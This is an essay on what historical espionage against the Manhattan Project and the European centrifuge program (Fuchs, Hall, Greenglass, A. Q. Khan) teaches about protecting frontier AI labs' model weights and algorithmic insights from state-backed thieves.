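# What historical espionage against strategic research programs teaches about frontier AI lab security

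## What a frontier AI lab has to protect, and from whom

Espionage against research programs is the secret taking of technical knowledge by or for a state that did not develop it. Since the 1940s, spies have taken designs and know-how for atomic bombs, uranium centrifuges, radar, jet engines and computer chips. Court records, declassified files and opened archives now document many of these thefts. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have since become targets too. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Former officials had told Congress in July that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn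 Congress*). OpenAI and Anthropic have begun recruiting from US intelligence (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

There is little public evidence of what spies have obtained from the labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, although it noted other breaches at leading AI companies. The record of espionage against older research programs is long, but how much of it applies to AI labs depends on how closely the labs' assets and attackers resemble those of the older programs.

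### Weights, insights and alignment research

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A frontier model's weights fill a file terabytes in size, which a careful lab keeps on guarded servers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why this file is worth stealing. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and a thief who steals the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into, which the file may reveal) and computers to run it on. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The developer can't monitor how the thief uses the model or refuse any requests.

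The size of the model file helps the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a memo. But customers expect the model to be available at all hours, so the lab cannot keep it offline.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Someone who stole the core of RLHF before its publication could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful and better behaved, even though the theft would not have given them a model to run.

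An algorithmic insight may take only a few sentences to state. It is recorded in code on developers' laptops, design documents and chat messages, and remembered by everyone who worked on it. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Stolen algorithmic insights can be very valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that average rate, a developer two years behind who stole all the missing know-how could reach the same result with about an eighth of the computing power. But the thief must already have chips, data and engineers. Using stolen weights takes far less of these, but the thief gets only one model,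 which will become outdated.

A competitor can also gain on a lab without stealing either asset. In distillation, it sends a model a huge number of questions through the public interface and trains another model on the answers. The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this to leading American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The nearest older equivalent is buying a machine and taking it apart, and the history of spies inside research programs is little help in stopping distillation.

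Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. Most of it is insights, which can be hard to separate from commercial know-how. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, made models both safer and easier to sell. The rest is test results and tools, such as software that tests or monitors a model. A record of which prompts got past a model's safeguards may have no market value but still be very useful to someone trying to get past them again. Labs also publish much of their alignment research, whereas no bomb program published its designs.

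### The attackers

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each row below gives rough ceilings on the people, time and money for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings |
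| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in recruiting sources and in physical operations | One year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

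RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describe defences that should stop the attacker class with the same number. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for very few targets. The class of operation a lab faces therefore depends partly on how badly a government wants what the lab has.

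Insiders are hard to place on this scale. RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against a disgruntled senior researcher takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal gang, even though the researcher has far less money and far more access. That makes sense for an employee who acts alone, but many historical spies were insiders working for a foreign service that supplied money, instructions and couriers. Those cases belong at OC4 or OC5, even if one person did all the copying.

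According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", which roughly corresponds to OC3. Others have made no public commitment on security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that nation-state threats exceed what any single company can handle, and that governments should share classified intelligence with the labs. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to labs, and the paper discloses that its advice could bring the firm business. The safety report, however, also notes that companies lack access to what governments know about who is likely to attack them.

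The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which then coordinated the US government's work against foreign spies, called Chinese actors the most active and persistent in economic espionage. It also named Russia's intelligence services and reported that some American allies used their broad access to US institutions to collect technology.

### Three ways in, and some terms

The cases cover three routes to a target's secrets: insiders, academic exchanges and suppliers. An insider uses legitimate access to pass on or take what they should not. Academic exchanges, which include visiting scholars, conferences and joint projects, put outsiders in contact with people who know the secrets. An intelligence officer can use that contact to try elicitation, which means steering a conversation so that the other person reveals more than they meant to. The supplier route uses a subcontractor,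 vendor, equipment maker or software provider that holds part of the secret or has a way into the target's systems.

All three are older than computer networks, and networks have changed them. In 2011, US intelligence agencies judged that cyber tools were a larger threat than traditional methods of economic espionage. Exfiltration, moving data out of an organisation without permission, used to be slow and physical. When the authorities arrested Dongfan Chung, an engineer who had worked for Rockwell and Boeing on the B-1 bomber and the space shuttle, they found 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house. The paper would have filled nearly four filing cabinets, but the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive pointed out that the same data would fit on one CD. A good insight can be written in a few lines, but model weights are large enough to bring back some of the old difficulty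 of moving stolen material. A single terabyte would fill about 1,400 CDs.

Compartmentalization means dividing a program so that each person learns only what their own work requires. It limits what any one spy can take, but it also hinders researchers who need to combine ideas. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down, such as how to get an unreliable process to work or which steps in a recipe matter. It spreads mainly when people move, so a thief who has every document may still fail to build what the documents describe.

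Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, stopping or deceiving another state's spies. Klehr and Haynes (2019) recount an example in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. In 1949, decoded Soviet cables led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee. An FBI agent wrote a memo that falsely named a lawyer for the Soviet purchasing agency as a government informant. Coplon stole the memo, and the FBI arrested her as she met a Soviet employee of the United Nations.

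### How far the record can be trusted

Coplon's case is known because the trap worked. Most known cases came to light because the spy failed in some similar way, and this skews nearly every lesson that might be drawn from them.

If the authorities catch nine of ten careless spies and one of ten careful ones, nine-tenths of the case files will describe careless people. Real collections of spy cases have a similar bias. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, studied 139 Americans whom the government had charged with spying, and acknowledged that undetected traitors were missing. One of the 139 was Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aerospace company Northrop. He offered radar documents for $25,000 to a man he thought was an officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, but who worked for the FBI. Taylor and Snow found many such stings. These cases show how the FBI caught volunteers,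 but they are a poor guide to agents whom a real Soviet officer recruited and trained.

The number of known past spies also keeps rising. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) compiled 209 cases for a research centre of the US Defense Department. The centre's earlier reports covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008. Some of the people added later had begun spying long before they were exposed. Herbig had no doubt that more cases remained unpublished or undiscovered.

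Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, is the clearest warning that the public record of espionage can be incomplete for decades. Until 1995 the public knew of two Soviet spies there. Decoded cables released that year identified a third. Klehr and Haynes named the fourth, Oscar Seborer, in 2019 from declassified FBI files, which show that the FBI had known of the allegation against him since 1955. For a time some writers also believed in another spy, "Perseus", because of KGB officers' memoirs. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet or Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect one of the real spies, who was still alive. Lessons drawn from the public record in 1994 would have rested on two of the four spies now known, and perhaps on a fictional one.

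Governments withhold evidence even when they prosecute. Taylor and Snow note that prosecutors tried the atomic spy Julius Rosenberg without the most damaging evidence against him, because using it would have exposed a secret method. Herbig writes that prosecutors often accept plea bargains for the same reason, so the final charge may be as mild as mishandling documents.

Damage estimates deserve even more suspicion. A counterintelligence service that wants a larger budget has reason to exaggerate the loss, while an agency that gave the spy a clearance has reason to understate it. Companies often fail to notice a theft, or keep quiet about it for fear of how investors and customers will react. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, noted that academic estimates of what economic espionage costs the United States range from $2 billion to $400 billion or more a year.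 That range is too wide to use in deciding how much to spend on security.

Court files also omit spies who looked at a program's defences and gave up. Taylor and Snow suspected that a full list of the KGB's attempts to win over Americans through friendship or romance would be much longer than their list of people who succumbed and were caught. Without a full list of attempts, nobody can work out how often a defence succeeds, and the best defences may appear least in the record.

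RAND had the same difficulty when it studied computer attacks. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based on detected operations would underestimate the threat. Outsiders cannot check what those experts know, though the Los Alamos case is consistent with what they said.

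A single well-documented theft can still prove that people got past security by a particular route. If the same weakness appears in several programs decades apart, a lab has good reason to check whether it shares that weakness. However, the cases cannot establish frequencies. If informants exposed a third of known spies, they do not necessarily expose a third of all spies. The best evidence comes from cases where records from the thief's side have also surfaced, because researchers can then compare what was taken with what the other side did with it.

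Five questions make the cases comparable: who had access, how the material left, how long the loss went unnoticed, what ended it, and what the thief gained. The fourth needs care because exposure by a defector is good luck, not evidence that the laboratory's security worked. The evidence on the fifth is usually the weakest. The pages in Chung's house indicate how much an engineer could have handed over between 1979 and 2006, but not how much reached China or whether any aircraft flew sooner because of it.

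## Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the wartime program in which the United States, Britain and Canada built the first atomic bombs. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. A laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. About 200,000 people took part. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the US Army from 1942, protected it with guards, censors and undercover agents. At least four people at Los Alamos still spied for the Soviet Union, and Groves's security forces caught none of them, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015).

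### Groves's defences

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how far he took it. Officials split up the production plants' blueprints so nobody could see the whole. Firms had to make and assemble equipment in different places. Workers at one uranium plant were given a plausible but false account of what they were producing.

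Groves also had his own semi-secret counterintelligence group, which John Lansdale, a lawyer turned army officer, ran from the Pentagon. It formally belonged to army intelligence, but Lansdale reported to Groves. When the Army decided to hand such work to its regional commands, Groves moved the group into the project. Its agents posed as electricians, gamblers and tourists. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

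Controls were tightest at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a nine-and-a-half-foot fence around the technical area, with alarms and 159 floodlights, and a second fence around the whole community. From December 1943 censors read all private mail, and the security office listened to some long-distance calls. Army security men watched the nearby towns.

The Manhattan Project's official history lists more than 1,500 leaks of secret information, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Investigators never traced any sabotage to enemy agents, and most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, for example, they investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235. The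 ministers had taken the idea from a Bible college's pamphlet.

Chasing loose talk was reasonable because Groves wanted to hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan, but it spread his agents thinly. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) concluded that the project could not concentrate on screening the few hundred people who knew enough to help the Soviet Union substantially. Groves also put speed ahead of screening. In July 1943 he ordered officials to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, despite Oppenheimer's past Communist associations, because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

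Investigators did find some Soviet spies. In early 1943 they learned that employees of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing information through local Communists to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts. In April 1944 the FBI discovered that a Soviet agent had recruited sources at the reactor laboratory in Chicago. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, identify the agent as Arthur Adams and one of his sources as the chemist Clarence Hiskey, whom the government never charged with espionage.

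These successes encouraged false confidence. In 1944 the official historians wrote that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood found this claim on a page declassified seventy years later. By the end of 1944, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were both working at Los Alamos and in touch with Soviet intelligence.

### Why Los Alamos was different

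Many scientists thought compartmentalization was slowing the project down. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, another physicist, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said the people who held the relevant facts were in different compartments, so nobody had realised that enough uranium-235 could be made for bombs. Groves thought the rule made people more efficient because they kept to their own work. Neither Szilard nor Groves could test his claim, but compartmentalization certainly caused problems, including a danger at Oak Ridge that Richard Feynman had to visit the plant to explain.

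Oppenheimer won a partial exemption for Los Alamos. Designing a bomb meant combining nuclear physics, chemistry, explosives and electronics, and he insisted that its designers had to talk freely. In return he accepted tight controls on contact with the outside. By June 1943 anyone at the laboratory could see a secret document if it would help their work, and no rule limited conversation. A weekly colloquium kept the scientists up to date on the whole effort.

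Groves complained that the Los Alamos colloquium covered too much, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting the scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although the Department of Energy says the laboratory needed both kinds of information.

Access to information at Los Alamos depended largely on rank. A technician was supposed to know only his own task, while a staff physicist could learn something about almost everything. Scientists also left documents unlocked, and night patrols collected about thirty of them a week.

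### Three insiders

Fuchs was a German physicist who had been a Communist activist and fled to Britain from the Nazis. The British government knew by 1941 that Gestapo reports named him as a Communist, but it couldn't check them. When Britain sent him and other scientists to join the American project, it certified him as trustworthy, and the Americans accepted this "without further inquiry", in the words of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They did not ask how Britain had checked him, because Britain was a sovereign ally.

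In New York in 1944, Klaus Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium-235 by pushing uranium gas through very fine barriers. He was one of three British scientists with complete access to that research. In August he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he helped develop the bomb. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, writes that he was almost the only senior researcher who knew both how to design the weapon and how to produce the material for it.

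Fuchs spied out of conviction. He approached Soviet intelligence himself as soon as he learned what his work was for. He took small sums of money, which Soviet officers pressed on their agents partly to make later blackmail possible. Nothing in his conduct gave him away, and colleagues knew him as scrupulous about security rules.

Fuchs's courier was Harry Gold, a chemist who, in Wellerstein's account, wanted friendship and approval more than money. The project was watching its scientists and the FBI was watching Soviet officials, so a meeting between a project scientist and a Soviet official would have been conspicuous. Gold belonged to neither group. He met Fuchs in New York, Boston and Santa Fe, collected packets of papers and took them to a Soviet intelligence officer at the New York consulate. Mail searches and wiretaps could not detect these handovers.

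The most important papers concerned implosion. A bomb must bring together enough nuclear fuel for a runaway chain reaction before the heat blows the fuel apart. With uranium-235, firing one piece into another, as in a gun, is enough. Plutonium from a reactor is harder to use because some of its atoms split spontaneously and can set off the reaction too early. Scientists at Los Alamos surrounded a ball of plutonium with explosives that fired simultaneously and quickly squeezed it to a much higher density. Shaped charges known as lenses evened the pressure on all sides. Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of this bomb, along with data on gaseous diffusion and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

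Hall was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He arrived in January 1944 at 18, straight from Harvard, and worked on implosion. That October he went to New York on leave for his nineteenth birthday, and he and his former roommate Saville Sax looked for a Soviet agent. Each found one, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. The agents doubted Hall until he showed them what he knew. Sax became his first courier, and Lona Cohen, an American working for Soviet intelligence, later took over.

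Late in life Hall said he had feared what the United States would do if it alone had the bomb. Wellerstein suspects that this was partly hindsight, and that teenage arrogance had a lot to do with it. A KGB record from the time, which the journalist Alexander Vassiliev copied after the Cold War, partly supports Hall. It shows him already arguing that the Soviet Union must not face blackmail at a peace conference. But the young Hall also called it "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing", a stronger loyalty than he later admitted. He was not especially discreet, either. According to The Nation, he told Roy Glauber, a friend and fellow physicist at Los Alamos, that he had met a Soviet agent. Glauber denied knowing anything when the FBI questioned him in 1966.

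David Greenglass, an army sergeant and machinist who had joined the Young Communist League at 16, made moulds for the explosive lenses. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring in New York, helped recruit him for Soviet intelligence. His case shows an odd weakness in compartmentalization. The project had not told Greenglass he was working on an atomic bomb, but the Soviet recruiters told his wife, and she told him.

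Once he knew, Greenglass found out far more than his duties required. He gave Gold sketches of the lens moulds and a list of people who might agree to spy, and he later supplied a diagram of the whole bomb with a written explanation. Money may have mattered more to him than to the others. He received a total of $850, then another $5,000 in 1950 to help him flee.

Greenglass could not explain much of the diagram he had drawn. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula describing the lenses, he couldn't provide it. After Gold had collected papers from both men on one trip, his Soviet superior told him a second visit to Greenglass was not worthwhile. Soviet intelligence later urged Greenglass to study science. Carr reaches a similar verdict on Oscar Seborer, the fourth spy, a technician who knew about the bomb's firing circuits but little about the physics.

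Compartmentalization therefore limited the damage that technicians could do. It was much less effective against physicists, whom the project had allowed to talk across the laboratory because the bomb could not otherwise be finished in time.

### Two copies of the same design

Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, so Moscow could use each man's reports to check the other's. This was a great advantage because Soviet leaders often distrusted what their own spies sent them.

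That distrust had also contributed to an earlier delay. In October 1941 Soviet intelligence obtained a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), says Moscow did nothing with it at first because the German army was approaching the city and the bomb was years away. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap because the material from Britain seemed too good. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, saw the report only about a year later and judged that very good physicists had written it.

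A false bomb design could have wasted years of work and scarce plutonium. The fear of one was reasonable, as the FBI showed in 1949 when it fed a false memo to Judith Coplon. With a second source, Soviet scientists did not have to decide whether to trust Fuchs alone, because they could compare independent accounts from people who worked on different parts of the problem. To fool them, American counterintelligence would have had to control both men or feed both the same convincing error. The American tests and the bombing of Nagasaki had already proved that the bomb worked, which agreement between the two sources could not do.

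The Soviet project's leaders had personal reasons to want this reassurance. A story circulated among them that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments, including executions, in case the first test failed. Holloway doubts the list existed but thinks the story shows what the scientists believed. Yulii Khariton, who headed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly. The bomb they tested in August 1949 closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki.

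### How Fuchs was found, and why Hall went free

None of the workplace controls exposed Fuchs. His downfall began with messages that Soviet officers had sent to Moscow about their agents' work.

Soviet missions in the United States sent important messages over commercial telegraph lines, and from 1939 the US Army collected copies. Soviet clerks enciphered the text by adding numbers from sheets of random digits. Such a cipher is unbreakable if each sheet is used only once, but some sheets had been duplicated. Benson and Warner explain in *Venona* (1996) that this flaw allowed American codebreakers and their allies to read portions of more than 2,900 telegrams from 1940 to 1948. The work, codenamed Venona, lasted almost four decades.

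The telegrams used cover names, so investigators had to match the names to real people by comparing details such as travel and assignments. In 1949, about five years after Fuchs began spying in the United States, the Americans passed Britain a lead that pointed to him. By then he headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory. A British investigator told Fuchs that the security service was certain of his guilt, without saying how it knew, and let him think he might keep his job. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and received a sentence of 14 years.

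Fuchs's confession exposed other members of the network. On 22 May 1950 he identified Gold from photographs that the FBI agent Robert Lamphere showed him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Gold confessed and named Greenglass, whose arrest led to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Soviet intelligence had saved effort by using Gold for both Fuchs and Greenglass, but this gave investigators a link from one to the other.

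Hall's separate couriers protected him. Venona had identified him in 1949, and in March 1951 FBI agents questioned him and Sax separately for three hours, but Hall denied everything. Wellerstein points out that Gold could not testify against Hall because he had never worked with him. The remaining evidence was the decrypted telegrams, which the government did not want to reveal and might not have been able to use in court. It never charged Hall, and the public learned about him only from the telegrams released in 1995.

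The Nation disputes this explanation. Hall's older brother Edward was an Air Force officer designing rocket engines for nuclear missiles. His FBI file shows that General Joseph Carroll, who ran Air Force investigations, took eleven weeks to let the bureau interview Edward. The Air Force promoted Edward soon afterwards, and in early 1952 the FBI wound down its pursuit of Theodore. The historian Peter Kuznick argues that prosecutors could have charged Theodore's wife to extract a confession, much as they had charged Ethel Rosenberg. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2023) also argues that Carroll quietly blocked the case.

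The timing is suggestive, but the file contains no order from Carroll to stop, and the Air Force says it has no records of his correspondence. The comparison with the Rosenbergs is also weak, because Greenglass and Gold testified against them and the prosecution had no such witness against Hall. The Air Force may have made it easier for the FBI to give up, but the lack of usable evidence is enough to explain why nobody charged Hall.

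### What the theft was worth

In their 2009 book *Spies*, Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev estimate that Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, enough to cover detailed engineering as well as basic ideas. The material's value depended on what Soviet scientists could have learned without it, and the US government itself published a good deal of information in August 1945.

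Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had commissioned the Smyth Report partly to define what former employees could discuss and what they had to keep secret. It described the methods of making bomb fuel and the scale of the effort but left out implosion. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), found that Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a checklist of problems to solve. Groves thought the important secrets were the technical details, while his critics thought the general outline would save a rival a lot of time. Gordin sides mostly with the critics. But Soviet intelligence had both the outline and many of the missing details.

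In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. Its staff had no Soviet records, so they estimated how much further along the American project would have been if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. The Americans had built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant before learning that gaseous diffusion was the best, and Fuchs had given the Soviets the theory behind that method.

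The estimate has several problems. It includes Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950 but may not have spied before that, and it leaves out Hall. It also assumes that the Soviets used the information to avoid the expensive false starts, but Holloway says they pursued every route to bomb fuel, as the Americans had. Even with Fuchs's data, they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

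Historians with access to Soviet sources can ask the better question of when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the spies. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway wrote that the best estimates pointed to 1951 or 1952, which implies that the spies saved two to three years. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, estimated the saving at two to five years. These are still judgments about something that never happened, and other historians commonly estimate one or two years.

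Shortages of material probably slowed the Soviet program more than problems with bomb design did. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked for the program in some way, about half of them mining or prospecting. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, but he was delayed by trouble producing plutonium, which stolen blueprints could not supply. The delays included a long shutdown of the first production reactor. In 1945 Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That find may have saved nearly as much time as the lower estimates for all Soviet atomic espionage.

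Obtaining a bomb design saves time only if designing the bomb would otherwise take longer than making the fuel, which is why Fuchs's warning about plutonium was so useful. Soviet scientists had no samples to test, and Holloway says the problem of spontaneous fission was entirely new to them. Without the warning, they might have discovered it only when their reactors began to produce plutonium, and would have had to start work on implosion then. Instead, they had a design ready by the time they had the fuel. If they had waited for enough uranium for the simpler gun design, they could not have tested a bomb before 1951, which fits Holloway's estimate.

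Secrecy inside the Soviet project reduced the benefit of espionage. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from. Many believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and they admired his intuition. They also repeated much of the work independently to make sure it was right. Gordin therefore leaves open whether espionage saved any time. I think it probably saved some, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

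Even Gordin accepts that the stolen material greatly reduced uncertainty. It made a long and costly failure less likely, which mattered to a government planning its foreign policy around the bomb. Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South before the Soviet test. He agreed in 1950, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to keep the Americans out, according to Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev. The Americans intervened anyway, but if that account is right, delaying the Soviet bomb by even a year or two might have postponed the war.

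## A. Q. Khan and the theft of the European centrifuge

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s, took the technology for making nuclear bomb fuel. He used it to start Pakistan's uranium enrichment program and later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had given Moscow a bomb design, but the Soviet Union did not have fuel for a bomb until years later.

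A gas centrifuge is a thin cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The spinning pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. One machine achieves very little, so a plant passes the gas through long chains of them, called cascades. The same process can enrich uranium modestly for power stations or further for bombs. The physics is simple, but a rotor made from the wrong metal breaks apart, and the bearings, motor and welds have to last for years. Working drawings spare an engineer much of the trial and error, and a parts list shows which materials work and which few companies can supply them.

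### Inside a subcontractor

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany developed centrifuges jointly through the company Urenco, which had its Dutch plant at Almelo. FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that belonged to the engineering group Stork and did centrifuge research under contract, hired Khan in May 1972 to work on metals. He had grown up in India, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven.

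Much of what Khan learned came through his job. *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) quotes a secret government report from July 1979, obtained by the Dutch radio programme VPRO Argos. The investigators concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. His tasks included testing welds in the piping of the 4-M, then the most modern Dutch model. When FDO needed some manufacturing reports in English, Khan offered to have his wife translate them and took them home, though some were classified as confidential. FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, later listed what the couple had translated.

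*Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study by a researcher at the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade, reports that Khan also translated technical documents on a German model, the G-2. Because a translator has to read the whole document, this work took Khan well beyond the metals and welds he needed to know about as a metallurgist, and beyond the Dutch part of the program.

Security checks on Khan had turned up nothing. Dutch interior minister Johan Remkes told the lower house of parliament in January 2006 that officials had also asked the Belgian security service about him, without result, and that people in the early 1970s had judged the need for secrecy differently. FDO may have been careless before Khan arrived. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive on Dutch nuclear power, two Czech trainees may have had access to all of FDO's secret centrifuge research from 1968.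 Three countries' governments shared the technology, but its security depended on how a subcontractor in one of them supervised its staff.

Better vetting might not have helped. Khan is said to have written twice to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in 1974 to offer his services. India conducted its first nuclear test that year, when Khan had already been at FDO for about two years. If he decided to help Pakistan only then, an investigator in 1972 would have found no plan.

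In 1975 Khan's behaviour began to attract attention, including at a nuclear trade fair in Basel that October. A security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had him taken off centrifuge work. A limited investigation found no grounds for further action, and FDO gave him a different position. In December he went to Pakistan and did not return. His employment formally ended in March 1976, which probably explains why some accounts date his departure to that year. The transfer cut him off from new secrets after more than three years of access, and it may have prompted him to leave.

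### Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, told investigators that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. He also said he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once.

The surviving records support only part of the claim by Veerman's supporters that he warned FDO repeatedly and that Khan could have been stopped if the company had listened. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), a review by the Dutch interior ministry, accepts that he twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975. He told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, but the ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only in general terms because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well.

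Veerman first made a detailed accusation in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, at a meeting with the parent company's management. An officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, attended the meeting.

FDO's response to the next warning was worse. In the summer of 1977 Veerman showed management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. According to BVD notes from 1979, Veerman said a director then asked him several times to hand the letter over, saying that it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman said he refused. He told the police much the same in 1980, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beslissing op klacht*, the minister's decision on his later complaint. Both records depend on his word, but the accounts agree and he gave them within a few years of the events.

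In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Netherlands' whistleblower authority concluded in 2020 that he was probably dismissed because of his reports.

Veerman also accused the state of intimidating him. In *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), published by the SP, a Dutch socialist party, he recalls being told to keep his mouth shut. He estimated that the BVD and the police had questioned him about thirty times. The ministry found records of three conversations with the BVD and one with the police, and no sign of threats. Its finding does not settle the matter, because it was judging its own security service from incomplete archives. But Veerman's later accounts contradicted one another, and even his son said he sometimes exaggerated.

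Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, doubts that taking Veerman's warnings seriously would have stopped Khan, although he thinks better intelligence work might have. His doubt is reasonable for 1975, when the warnings were vague and anonymous. By September 1976 the drawings could no longer be recovered, but Khan was only starting to buy equipment in Europe. A prompt alert to Urenco's suppliers could still have made those purchases much harder.

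The Dutch did not alert their partners, Britain and West Germany, to the leak. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked in parliament why the Dutch had not told them for "four long years" (Hansard, 1980). Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that she had made her concern "very clear" to her Dutch counterpart.

### The failed prosecution and the CIA claim

The German television channel ZDF reported on Khan in 1979, and the Dutch government then opened an inquiry. The BVD wanted to interview Khan's wife but found she had already left, according to BVD minutes (1979). A long talk with his brother produced almost nothing new.

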